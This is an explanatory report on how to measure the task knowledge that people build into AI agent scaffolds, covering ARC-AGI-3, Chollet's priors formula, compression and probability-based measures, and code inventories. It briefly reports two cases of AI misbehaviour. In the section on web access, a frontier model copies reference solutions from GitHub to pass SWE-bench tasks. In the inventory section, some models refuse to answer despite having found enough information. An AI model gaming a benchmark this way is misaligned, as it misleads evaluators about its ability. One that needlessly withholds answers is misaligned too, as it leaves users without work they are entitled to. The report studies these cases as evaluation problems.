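# Measuring the human contribution inside an AI scaffold

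## What a scaffold adds to a model and why people try to measure it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as by searching the web, editing files or filling in forms, with little human supervision. It is built around a language model, a trained network that takes in text or images and returns text. On its own, the model cannot carry out actions such as opening a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. People therefore write software that assembles the model's input, carries out the action named in its reply, and feeds back the result. This software is called the scaffold, and it includes prompts, control code, tools, memory and rules for retrying.

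The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffold" in nearly the same sense, for an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model. Many researchers say "harness" instead, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. A system is one model running in one scaffold. When someone tests an agent, the score is for the whole system.

Scaffolds make credit hard to assign. If a prompt explains how one airline's booking form behaves, some of the credit for the system's success with that form belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, and that success is a poor guide to how the model would handle a different form. The same uncertainty applies to claims that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a proposal for how to report agent results, audits public reports making such claims and finds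 that they lack information readers would need to separate the model's contribution from that of the support around it.

### One step of a game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes an AI test made up of 135 short turn-based games, most of them private. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move, pressing a key or clicking on a cell. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and avoided resemblance to existing games. The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. For each level a system finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system used, and squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10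 earns 1% for that level.

Partway through one of these games, the code in ARC Prize's first scaffold converts the current grid to text, places it after a short fixed prompt, and attaches a record of earlier turns. The model receives nothing else. The prompt states that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that the last action in its reply will take effect. The model returns text, the code picks out the final action and passes it to the game, and the game produces a new grid.

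Choosing what a scaffold keeps for the next turn needs care. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) describes a scaffold that kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. If the model inferred on its third turn that red cells are walls, that discovery was available on later turns only if the visible reply included it, and only until that reply was dropped.

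*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes the same cycle formally, treating a scaffold $h$ as three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$. The record $s_t$ holds everything available at step $t$: the history, any files or plan, the state of the environment and the remaining budget. The scaffold first builds the model's context from this record, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$. The model $m$ then replies with an action $a_t$ drawn from its response distribution $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, which is the only place the model enters the cycle. Next, $U_h$ executes the action, collects an observation $o_t$ and updates the record to $s_{t+1}$. $T_h$ determines when to stop.

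Even a minor part of the loop can decide whether an attempt succeeds. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must write its tool calls in a strict data format and misplaces a comma. One scaffold's parser rejects the call and the attempt fails, while a more lenient parser repairs the comma in the same output and the attempt succeeds.

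### Knowledge, access and effort

A scaffold can improve a score in largely unrelated ways, and the argument about human contribution concerns only one of them.

**Task knowledge** is information that helps with a particular task or family of tasks and with little else, such as a hint about the rules of one game. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a scaffold that completes every public game in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying a human's recorded moves. The recording contains all the knowledge, so a model placed in this scaffold would have nothing left to do.

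A scaffold can supply task knowledge through its code as well as through advice to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must collect trade records page by page from an unreliable data service. The service sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in summary rows. In the original scaffold, the control code retried failed requests, removed duplicates, dropped summary rows and submitted the result, while the model filled in slots in a template. The model didn't need to be warned about duplicates because the code already removed them. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask which decisions the scaffold makes and which the model makes, and they build versions of the scaffold that return some or all of the scaffold's decisions to the model.

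A long prompt does not necessarily contain much task knowledge. Zhu and colleagues compare the prompt of a function-calling test, which specifies an output format in about 200 words, with the roughly 2,000-word prompt of smolagents, a general-purpose scaffold. The longer prompt has worked examples and a procedure for surveying facts, planning and replanning, most of which would be useful on almost any task.

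**Access** covers the tools a model can call, the memory it can consult and the observations it receives. Examples include keeping the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and giving it a command line for running code, neither of which contains facts about a particular game. Some tools, however, also supply knowledge. A ready-made maze solver is mostly knowledge about mazes, and ARC Prize counts even hand-picking tools for its games as building human insight into a system.

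**Computing effort** is the number of attempts, samples and hours a scaffold uses. If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which evaluators call pass@k. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time reaches about 58% with three attempts, even though the model itself has not changed. To benefit from this, the scaffold also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, such as a set of software tests. These tests may contain a good deal of human knowledge about the task.

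### Who wrote it

Finding task knowledge inside a scaffold does not show that a person put it there, because the model may have written it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes running GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. In a maze-like game with guards, the model first wrote a navigation program, then added combat rules, then wrote a separate program to predict the guards' patrols. By the end, the system held a small library of task-specific software that no person had written and that was probably useful only for that game.

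Automated search produces a similar situation. Several research groups now let a program rewrite a scaffold repeatedly and keep the versions that score best. The finished scaffold may contain many task-specific tricks that no engineer wrote, although people chose the tasks and the scoring rule.

"Human contribution" here means the task knowledge in a scaffold that came from people rather than from the model or a search. This definition excludes test preparation done through training, such as training a model on thousands of imitation test items. Inspecting the scaffold can't reveal that preparation because it is stored in the network. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

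### Whose score is it?

ARC Prize gives the clearest reasons for excluding the human contribution. It considers general intelligence to be the ability to handle problems that nobody specifically designed or trained the system for. On that view, a scaffold full of strategies for ARC-AGI-3 spoils the measurement, because the score partly reflects what *ARC-AGI-3* calls "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" the system. The foundation objects equally to scaffolds tuned on the public games and scaffolds that contain strategies for this type of game in general. It wants systems to be tested like a person who enters the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. It holds that a future general intelligence would not need outside help prepared for each new task. It also cites an early trial in which scaffolds that researchers had built around three of the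 games did not work reliably on the others.

ARC Prize considers scaffold-building economically valuable and runs a separate community leaderboard for scaffolded systems. It expects the most general scaffolding ideas to become part of the models themselves. By its account, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's model o1. Such changes make it hard to draw a sharp line between model and scaffold. Commercial models add to the difficulty because testers reach them through an interface and cannot see what else the provider runs behind it.

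The opposing camp doubts that there is a bare model to measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a long task, a model sees only the part of the record that the scaffold passes on, and can correct its errors only through the feedback that the scaffold returns. The paper argues that a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent, although people also read it as a property of the model or as a sign of progress on the benchmark. Experiments have led others to the same view. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that Harness-Bench, a comparison of scaffolds, recommends reporting ability for the combination of model and scaffold. Anthropic says that when it evaluates an agent, it is evaluating the two working together.

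OpenAI's more specific complaint is that a scaffold that discards a model's earlier reasoning tests it under conditions unlike those in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It has an interest in higher scores, but the factual point is sound. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the official leaderboard as using no harness, but somebody still had to choose what to keep and what to discard. In this report's terms, that was a rather minimal generic scaffold, meaning one written without a particular task in mind.

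This affects little of ARC Prize's case, which was mainly against giving models task knowledge. The settings that OpenAI wanted switched on add access but contain no information about any game. ARC Prize has since moved some way towards OpenAI's position. Its *Official Testing Policy* now allows two harnesses. The Standard harness has a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and lets the model carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features. ARC Prize labels the results separately, and the same model can score very differently under the two. Extra tools stay off unless ARC Prize declares them.

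Zhu and colleagues compare the choice between evaluating a model and evaluating the whole system to motor racing. Anyone comparing engines has to fix the chassis, while anyone buying a car should test the whole car. But no scaffold is neutral, since a fixed one may suit one model's habits better than another's. The ComtradeBench audit by Zhang and colleagues offers a stricter rule, that the model must make the decisions a test claims to measure. If the scaffold makes them, the evaluator should either return them to the model or call the result a system score.

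Someone choosing a product for a known job is right to evaluate the system as a whole, but the human contribution still matters. Two systems can earn the same test score, one because its model worked out the tasks and the other because an engineer worked them out beforehand. They will perform differently on a task the engineer never saw.

### General agency and five ways to approach it

That last situation is the one that matters for general agency, the ability to reach goals across unfamiliar tasks without people preparing the system for each one. Definitions of generality often consider only breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2026), for example, ranks agents on five levels, from mastery of a single task, such as one game, to the full range of human cognitive work. General agency requires breadth, but its definition also excludes preparation for each task, because otherwise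 a company with enough engineers could climb several of those levels by writing a new scaffold for every field.

Researchers have proposed five ways to estimate how much of a system's success comes from such preparation. One is a theoretical definition that treats the task knowledge built into a system as a quantity of information. A cruder method counts the prompts, code and examples that people wrote. Ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and records the change in score. Transfer tests apply a scaffold to tasks its builders did not have in mind and measure how much of its benefit remains. Score spread is how much one model's score varies when only the scaffold changes. An evaluator can compute it without reading the scaffold's code.

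## A theoretical definition of the task knowledge built into a system

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles, defined built-in knowledge before the argument about scaffolds began. Chollet worried that developers can get a high score on almost any test, either by using masses of training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test item and writes a program that produces it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet wanted tests of what he calls developer-aware generalization, meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before, so he needed to quantify what the developer had already supplied.

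### Complexity in bits

He took his unit from algorithmic information theory, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity $H(s)$ of a bit string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

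Relative complexity, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. The length of $s_2$ doesn't count. If $s_1$ is $s_2$ written backwards, a very short program is enough, however long the strings are. If the two strings are unrelated, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is about as large as $H(s_1)$. The difference $H(s_1) - H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is therefore the amount of information that $s_2$ contains about $s_1$. Programs are also strings of bits, so the same subtraction measures how much information one program contains about another.

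### A system's priors

Chollet pictures a system that practises a task and then produces a program for doing it. $Sol$ is the shortest program that performs the task at some chosen level of skill. $IS$ is the whole system before practice begins, including its learning procedure and the contents of its memory. The system's priors about the task are

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

$P$ ranges from 0, for a system that would not help anyone write the solution, to 1, for a system from which one could read the solution directly.

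Chollet's $P$ counts only the information relevant to the task, whereas $H(IS)$ is the total information in the system. A model trained on a whole library is enormously complex, but if nothing in the library bears on one obscure game, its priors about that game are close to zero. The irrelevant information adds almost nothing to $P$ beyond a few bits for locating the useful part. Similarly, the 2,000-word general-purpose scaffold prompt that Zhu and colleagues examined could easily contain less relevant information about a given game than a one-line hint.

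A companion quantity, the developer-aware generalization difficulty of a task, uses the same ingredients:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\, IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

$TrainSol$ is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice situations. The formula gives the fraction of the solution that someone would still have to write with both $TrainSol$ and the system in hand. Confusingly, Chollet's wording points the opposite way, since he describes the quantity as the fraction of the solution "explained by" those two things. If practice gives away the entire solution, the formula yields 0 and the wording would yield 1. His discussion agrees with the formula: he calls a task difficult when the test demands behaviour that differs a lot from what was enough in practice. There is a similar slip with $P$, whose formula gives the explained part while a sentence in the definition just before it describes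 the part still missing. The formulas are the versions to trust, because his definition of intelligence makes sense only with them:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

The average runs over a range of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the required skill and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that skill, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. $E$ is experience, the relevant new information the system receives during practice, as a fraction of $H(Sol)$. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that involve uncertainty.

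Priors increase the denominator, which lowers the result. They also shrink the numerator, because $GD$ is calculated relative to the initial system. A system that starts with the whole solution has a $GD$ of zero and scores zero for the task, however well it performs. ARC Prize's scaffold that replays a human's recorded moves is about as close to that limit as a real system can get.

### The scaffold's share

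Chollet's paper doesn't discuss scaffolds, but applying his definition to one takes a single subtraction. Let $M$ be the model and $S$ the scaffold, both as they stand before the first task. The scaffold's share is the rise in priors when it joins the model:

$$P(M+S) - P(M) = \frac{H(Sol \mid M) - H(Sol \mid M, S)}{H(Sol)}$$

Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Given the model alone, a programmer would still have to write 600 bits, so $P(M)$ is 0.40. Given the model and the scaffold together, 150 bits remain, so $P(M+S)$ is 0.85. The scaffold supplies 450 bits, which is 45% of the solution and three quarters of the 600 bits missing from the model.

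Under the intelligence formula, the scaffolded system scores about a twentieth as high as the model alone for reaching the same skill. Suppose that practice supplies another 100 bits in both cases, and that the shortest solution to the practice situations contains all of them. For the model alone, $GD$ is 0.50 and priors plus experience also come to 0.50, so the ratio is 1. With the scaffold, $GD$ drops to 0.05 and priors plus experience rise to 0.95, so the ratio is about 0.05.

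The scaffold's share depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose the scaffold alone holds 700 of the 1,000 bits, and 250 of those duplicate what the model knows. Counting the scaffold first gives it all 700 bits and leaves the model with only 150. Counting the model first gives the 250 shared bits to the model and leaves the scaffold with 450. That seems right here, since telling a model what it already knows contributes little. It also means that a scaffold has no fixed share, because the same files contribute less when the model knows more.

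The priors exclude anything the model writes for itself during the task, such as the guard-prediction code that GPT-6 Astra wrote in PRO-LONG, because it comes after the starting point. For work done before the starting point, the definition doesn't distinguish between human and automated authorship, so a trick that an engineer typed counts for the same number of bits as one that an automated search found. To measure the human contribution, $S$ must therefore contain only what people wrote. $P(M)$ includes any task knowledge the model learned in training.

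### The trouble with H

Nobody can carry out this subtraction exactly, because no program can compute $H$. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's having a complexity above a million bits.

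The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. But subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference between the true minimum lengths. If the shortest known program for the model alone is 900 bits long but the true minimum is 600, the scaffold in the example appears to supply 750 bits instead of 450.

Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors and having test designers list every prior they assume. ARC Prize follows the same strategy when it refuses to allow preparation for its games. It tries to keep prior knowledge low without measuring it.

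Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a column written as a conversation, makes a more damaging point about the fractions, which is that they depend on the programming language used to define $H$. Switching languages changes $H$ by at most a constant, which Chollet treats as harmless, but the constant can be arbitrarily large and so can change the fractions drastically. Gurevich takes a task whose generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which makes an easy task almost maximally hard.

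The scaffold's share is affected in the same way. Adding a million bits to every complexity in the worked example lowers $P(M)$ from 0.40 to 0.0004 and $P(M+S)$ to about 0.0008. The scaffold's contribution of 450 bits doesn't change, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, which is a good reason to report the share in bits. But even a share in bits can depend on the language. Gurevich also considers a language with a short built-in command that prints one particular long string. If that string is $Sol$, every complexity in the example falls to almost nothing and the scaffold has nothing left to supply.

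The student in the dialogue suggests fixing one language with as little built into it as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. He adds that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of $H$, so no algorithm can approximate it with a guaranteed error. He doesn't find the formalism convincing, though he thinks it can still serve as motivation and inspiration. He also doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, which he considers only one manifestation of it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. This question is easier to answer for scaffolds than for intelligence, because the phenomenon is the knowledge that somebody put in the files.

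### Compression and probability

The simplest way to estimate $H$ is with a file compressor. The compressed file and the decompressor together reproduce the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on $H$. But ordinary compressors only exploit repetition and uneven frequencies, so they shrink a million digits of π about as little as random digits, even though a short program can generate the digits of π. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes two methods designed to detect such patterns. The Coding Theorem Method runs huge numbers of tiny programs and treats the strings they output most often as simple. The Block Decomposition Method extends this to longer objects by cutting them into pieces and adding only a little to the total for each repeated piece.

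All of these approximate $H(S)$, the total information in the scaffold, when applied to a scaffold's files. A scaffold can't supply more bits than it contains, so the figure is at best an upper bound on the scaffold's share.

A language model provides a better ruler, because it already knows a great deal about English and code. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the method. A model $M$ reads a text $x$ after some context $c$ and assigns a probability to each successive token, the word fragments it works in. The code length is

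$$L_M(x \mid c) = -\sum_t \log_2 p_M(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

A standard coding technique can turn those probabilities into a compressed file of about this length, so the number is an upper bound, relative to that model and that way of encoding the text. If $x$ is the scaffold's prompt, the result approximates $H(S \mid M)$, the information in the prompt that the model could not have predicted. Stock advice to plan carefully takes few bits, and a hint that the red cells in one game are walls takes more. The number measures how novel the text is to the model rather than how much it helps, so a random password also takes many bits.

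To get at relevance, one needs a solution to compare against. If $z$ is a known solution and $p$ a prompt, the model's own probabilities give the prompt's value directly:

$$\log_2 \frac{P_M(z \mid p)}{P_M(z)}$$

A value of 10 bits means that the prompt makes the model about a thousand times as likely to write exactly $z$. Achille and Soatto, in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), define the underlying notion, algorithmic mutual information, in terms of program lengths. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, derives the probability version by replacing the universal computer with the language model. He also notes that Xie and colleagues had already proposed a similar measure of human contribution to AI-assisted writing. They divide the value by $-\log_2 P_M(z)$, giving a fraction of the same form as Chollet's $P$. If $z$ takes 600 bits to encode without the prompt and 150 with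 it, the value is 450 bits and the fraction is three quarters.

This quantity is easy to compute but also easy to inflate. Pass imagines that a model proves a conjecture of Erdős without help, and that someone then declares the result to be the proof followed by a long random string. A prompt containing only the random string would then receive an enormous value, although it has nothing to do with the mathematics. The evaluator has to decide what the product is before measuring anything, and $z$ is only one of many ways to write down a correct solution.

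### Knowledge the model already has

Chollet's definition has a similar problem because $H(Sol \mid IS)$ measures the distance to one particular program, the shortest solution, which he remarks the system need not be able to produce. A scaffold could contain a complete, working solution that looks nothing like $Sol$, and the definition could count little of it as task knowledge.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoid this with a slightly different quantity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ given access to the model's weights $\theta$. Any program that reaches the score counts. They bound this length from above by writing programs that reach the score, each consisting of a Python script together with a prompt, some training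 examples or a small set of extra weights. They compress the prompts and examples with the model itself, so predictable text adds almost nothing to the program's length.

They can't estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program that would do the same job without a model, so they can't say how much a model knows about a task. The scaffold's share doesn't depend on that term. $H(Sol)$ appears only in the denominator, and it drops out when the answer is in bits. Both remaining terms take the model as given, which makes this kind of estimate at least possible, subject to the caveat about subtracting upper bounds.

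Their results show that a little information can produce a large gain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% straight after pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of that program was the bare script, which takes 3,704 bits for the prompting methods and 2,832 for training on a few examples, leaving at most about 1,500 bits for the content. That is too little to teach arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the model already had nearly all of these skills and the program brought them out.

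Researchers call this eliciting, as opposed to teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which proposes a measure in bits for what a model absorbs during further training, points out that accuracy can rise in either case and doesn't cleanly separate them. A prompt that merely elicits can raise the score greatly while adding hardly any bits. I would count this in favour of Chollet's definition, because the small number correctly reflects how little task knowledge the person who wrote the prompt contributed, while the score gain would overstate it.

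Still, the number of bits depends heavily on the state of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to bring the pre-trained Olmo3-7B to its best GSM8K score. With the final version of the model, which had been trained further, including on GSM8K's training problems, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. A scaffold full of worked examples could therefore add a lot of task knowledge to the earlier version but almost none to the final one.

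### Information and effort

Even an exact measurement of $H$ would leave out the computation needed to use information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by searching every possible continuation, given far more time than anyone has. The shortest solution to chess is therefore small. By this measure, an opening book adds almost nothing to a system that already has the rules, although it would help any real player. Chollet left computation out deliberately and lists it as a possible addition to later definitions.

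What a learner can use also depends on what it has already learned. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a learner who must acquire one prerequisite before four further ideas make sense. Learning the prerequisite raises the amount the learner can take in per round of teaching from 1 bit to about 2.3 bits, even though the lesson's content hasn't changed. Similarly, a hint in a scaffold may be useless to one model and decisive for another.

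The classical repair is due to Leonid Levin, who added the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The charge is gentle, since a search of $2^{300}$ steps pays only 300 bits, and exhaustive chess might still come out ahead of a large practical engine. Pass gets around this by looking at what a particular model does when it actually runs. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model many times with the prompt and many times without it, recording the reasoning it writes before answering.
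2. At each point in a run, find the probability that the model would produce the target if it had to answer there. Divide the cost up to that point, measured in tokens, by this probability. The result is the expected cost of getting the target by repeated attempts.
3. Take the lowest such cost in each run, then the median over runs.
4. The prompt's value is the base-2 logarithm of the median cost without the prompt divided by the median cost with it.

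A prompt worth $b$ bits thus reduces the effort needed to reach the target by a factor of $2^b$. Pass uses the median so that one very lucky line of thought can't determine the result.

He tried it on twelve GSM8K problems with a small reasoning model, running each problem 64 times with the first step of the reference solution as a hint and 64 times without. For six problems, the hint had a positive value at all three points he marked in the distribution of runs. In five of those six, the hint made the right answer *less* likely if the model had to answer at once. It helped only because the model then needed less reasoning to reach the answer. Twelve problems and one small model prove little about prompts in general, but they do show that a probability ratio measured without any reasoning can give the wrong sign for a hint's value.

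Pass's bits measure the effort a scaffold saves the model, so they differ from Chollet's. A scaffold that supplies 450 bits of a solution would count as 450 of Pass's bits only if the model had to guess them blindly, at odds of one in $2^{450}$. If the model could work out the same facts with eight times the reasoning, the scaffold would count as 3. Pass's count can also be the larger of the two, because a single token can raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits. For general agency, I find Pass's measure more telling, because a system whose model could have found the missing knowledge with little effort hardly depends on the person who wrote it down.

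The definition also applies fairly well to agents. Where an automatic check exists, such as a set of software tests, the target can be "a solution that passes", so nobody needs to specify an exact text in advance. Pass allows the recorded reasoning to include tool calls, provided that the evaluator counts them toward the total. If the typical run passes after 80,000 tokens in a generic scaffold and after 10,000 once someone adds task-specific advice, the advice is worth 3 bits. On hard tasks, however, the unaided model often never passes. If more than half the runs fail outright, the median token count is infinite and the advice's value is undefined. An evaluator who stops each run at 10 million tokens can then say only that the advice is worth at least about 10 bits.

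## Counting the prompts, code and examples that people wrote

The evaluator lists the prompts, code and examples that people added to a scaffold for the task and reports their total size, which doesn't require running a model. This measure is crude because length is a poor indicator of relevance, but the size of a scaffold does limit how much task knowledge it can supply.

### Taking the inventory

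A count starts from a baseline, a generic scaffold that the evaluator treats as free of task knowledge. For coding agents the usual choice is mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives a model a command line and little else. SWE-bench, a family of tests in which agents repair real faults in open-source software, runs every model in it for the default view of its leaderboard. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, includes it as the minimal case. With a baseline in hand, the evaluator does three things:

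1. List everything the scaffold has that the baseline lacks: instructions, worked examples, tools, control rules (when to retry, when to stop) and parsers that interpret the model's replies.
2. Mark each item as generic or task-specific, and note who or what wrote it.
3. Add up the task-specific items that people wrote, in words, lines, compressed bytes or hours of labour.

Different units can give very different measures of the same contribution. Line counts depend on coding style, and measuring compressed size removes some of that effect. Counting hours includes work that leaves almost no trace in the files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairing a coding test whose task descriptions often left out things that the grading checked. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging suspected faults, yet most of the repairs for missing requirements were short additions,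 such as an exact value or the order of some output, which would add very little to a word count.

Choosing the baseline takes judgement. The team that built mini-SWE-agent also built SWE-bench, according to *mini-swe-agent*, the project's page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. They didn't tailor the scaffold to any one software fault, but they did write it for software engineering. Whether its command line counts as an addition depends on the test. In a coding test it's part of the baseline, while ARC Prize objects even to hand-picked tools for its games.

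The line between generic and task-specific advice likewise depends on which tasks are being considered. "Run the project's tests before you submit" is generic if they are all programming tasks, and specific if they also include booking flights. Some advice is in the task text instead of the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of agents across nine tests, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note that the tasks in AssistantBench, a web-research test, tell agents not to guess. They think this instruction belongs in the scaffold. It affected scores, because some models followed it so literally that they refused to answer even when they had found enough information, but an inventory of the scaffold alone would leave it out.

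Program length can help somewhat in identifying the generic parts of a scaffold. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's designers checked whether two games were too alike by asking if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. An evaluator could similarly call part of a scaffold generic if it shortens the solutions to many unrelated tasks. ARC Prize's threshold is hard to meet, though. If the two separate solutions are equally long and as short as possible, the games count as too alike only when the second needs almost no code of its own. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the tasks.

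### Size as a ceiling

The guarantee follows from the subtraction in the previous section, which gave the scaffold's share in bits as $H(Sol \mid M) - H(Sol \mid M, S)$. Here $M$ can stand for the model in the baseline scaffold and $S$ for the additions.

Suppose a programmer has $M$ but not $S$, and wants to write the solution. One route is to write a program that reproduces the additions, and then a second program that produces the solution from $M$ and the additions together. The shortest such programs have lengths $H(S \mid M)$ and $H(Sol \mid M, S)$. The shortest program for the solution can't be longer than this detour, apart from a few bits $c$ that mark where the first part ends:

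$$H(Sol \mid M) \le H(S \mid M) + H(Sol \mid M, S) + c$$

Moving one term across gives the ceiling:

$$H(Sol \mid M) - H(Sol \mid M, S) \;\le\; H(S \mid M) + c \;\le\; L(S \mid M) + c'$$

$L(S \mid M)$ is the compressed length of the additions. Any compression method is allowed, including one that uses the model's own predictions, and $c'$ also covers the decompression program. The ceiling requires estimating only one quantity, and a poor compressor can only make the ceiling too high. Estimating the share itself meant subtracting one upper bound from another, which was unsafe. If the additions compress to 300 bits, they can't have supplied the 450 bits of the earlier example, whatever the system scored.

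### Forty words and a recording

ARC Prize published the whole prompt of its official scaffold for the launch of ARC-AGI-3. The prompt has five sentences, 40 words and 201 characters. At eight bits per character, with no compression, that is about 1,600 bits.

A complete solution to one game can be about that small. On each turn a player presses one of five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Choosing among these seven kinds of action takes fewer than 3 bits, and a click takes another 12 to pick one of the 4,096 cells. For a game with six levels of 50 moves each, a recording of a winning run would take under 900 bits if every move were a key press and about 4,500 if every move were a click. Fifty moves per level is a generous estimate, since ARC Prize gives that figure for a long level of one of its games. So even within its raw ceiling, the prompt could contain most of a solution to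 some game.

Even without reading the prompt, we can rule out that it holds much knowledge about any one game, because ARC Prize uses the same 40 words for every game. Its official scores for frontier models come from 55 private games. Knowledge specific to each game has to fit within the same 1,600 bits, which leaves an average of at most 29 bits per game, plus the small terms. Reusing a scaffold unchanged across many unrelated tasks is an easy way to lower the ceiling on task-specific knowledge. It doesn't limit knowledge that the games have in common, such as the fact that they can be won.

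The scaffold that replays a human's moves is at the other extreme. It completes all 25 public games, and on the same assumptions its recordings would fit in 3 to 14 kilobytes. The 2,000-word smolagents prompt, which gives general advice on how to plan, would also take up roughly 12 kilobytes. It would therefore be hard to distinguish by byte count from a file containing full answers to all 25 games.

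### What a short file can reach

The ceiling holds only if $S$ includes everything the scaffold gives the model access to. The files people wrote are often a small part of that.

In the simplest case, the count leaves out the work inside an imported library. One line can load a whole chess engine. The winner of the first public ARC competition, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of operations that people had written for such puzzles, and solved about 20% of the private test. Much of the human contribution was in that library of operations, but importing it into a new scaffold would add only one line to the count.

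The ceiling becomes useless when the model has web access, because an accurate $S$ would have to include sites such as the code-hosting site GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once they blocked the site. Nobody had put a solution into the scaffold, but it allowed network access, and the solutions were online because the test uses real faults that programmers have already fixed.

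Dan and colleagues closed these routes one at a time. Their revised test lets the agent's machine contact only the model, removes the project history that contained the fixes, and grades the agent's changes on a fresh copy of the project. Under those conditions, a count of the files is informative again. An evaluator who can't block outside access should at least list the libraries, sites and tools the system could use, because a count of words or lines won't show them.

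### A hundred lines and half a million

Coding agents show that size and success are only weakly related. The agent itself in mini-SWE-agent is described on PyPI as "some 100 lines of python", with a bit more code for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts it. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has roughly 512,000 lines. That figure emerged when Anthropic accidentally published material from which readers could recover the source code. If both numbers are right, Claude Code is about 5,000 times as large as the agent itself in mini-SWE-agent.

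Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven such scaffolds, about four million lines in total. mini-SWE-agent has one tool, one prompt template and a history that simply grows. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system, a user interface and plugin support. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the extra code in the large scaffolds is mostly for safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility. None of these purposes involves knowledge about a particular software fault.

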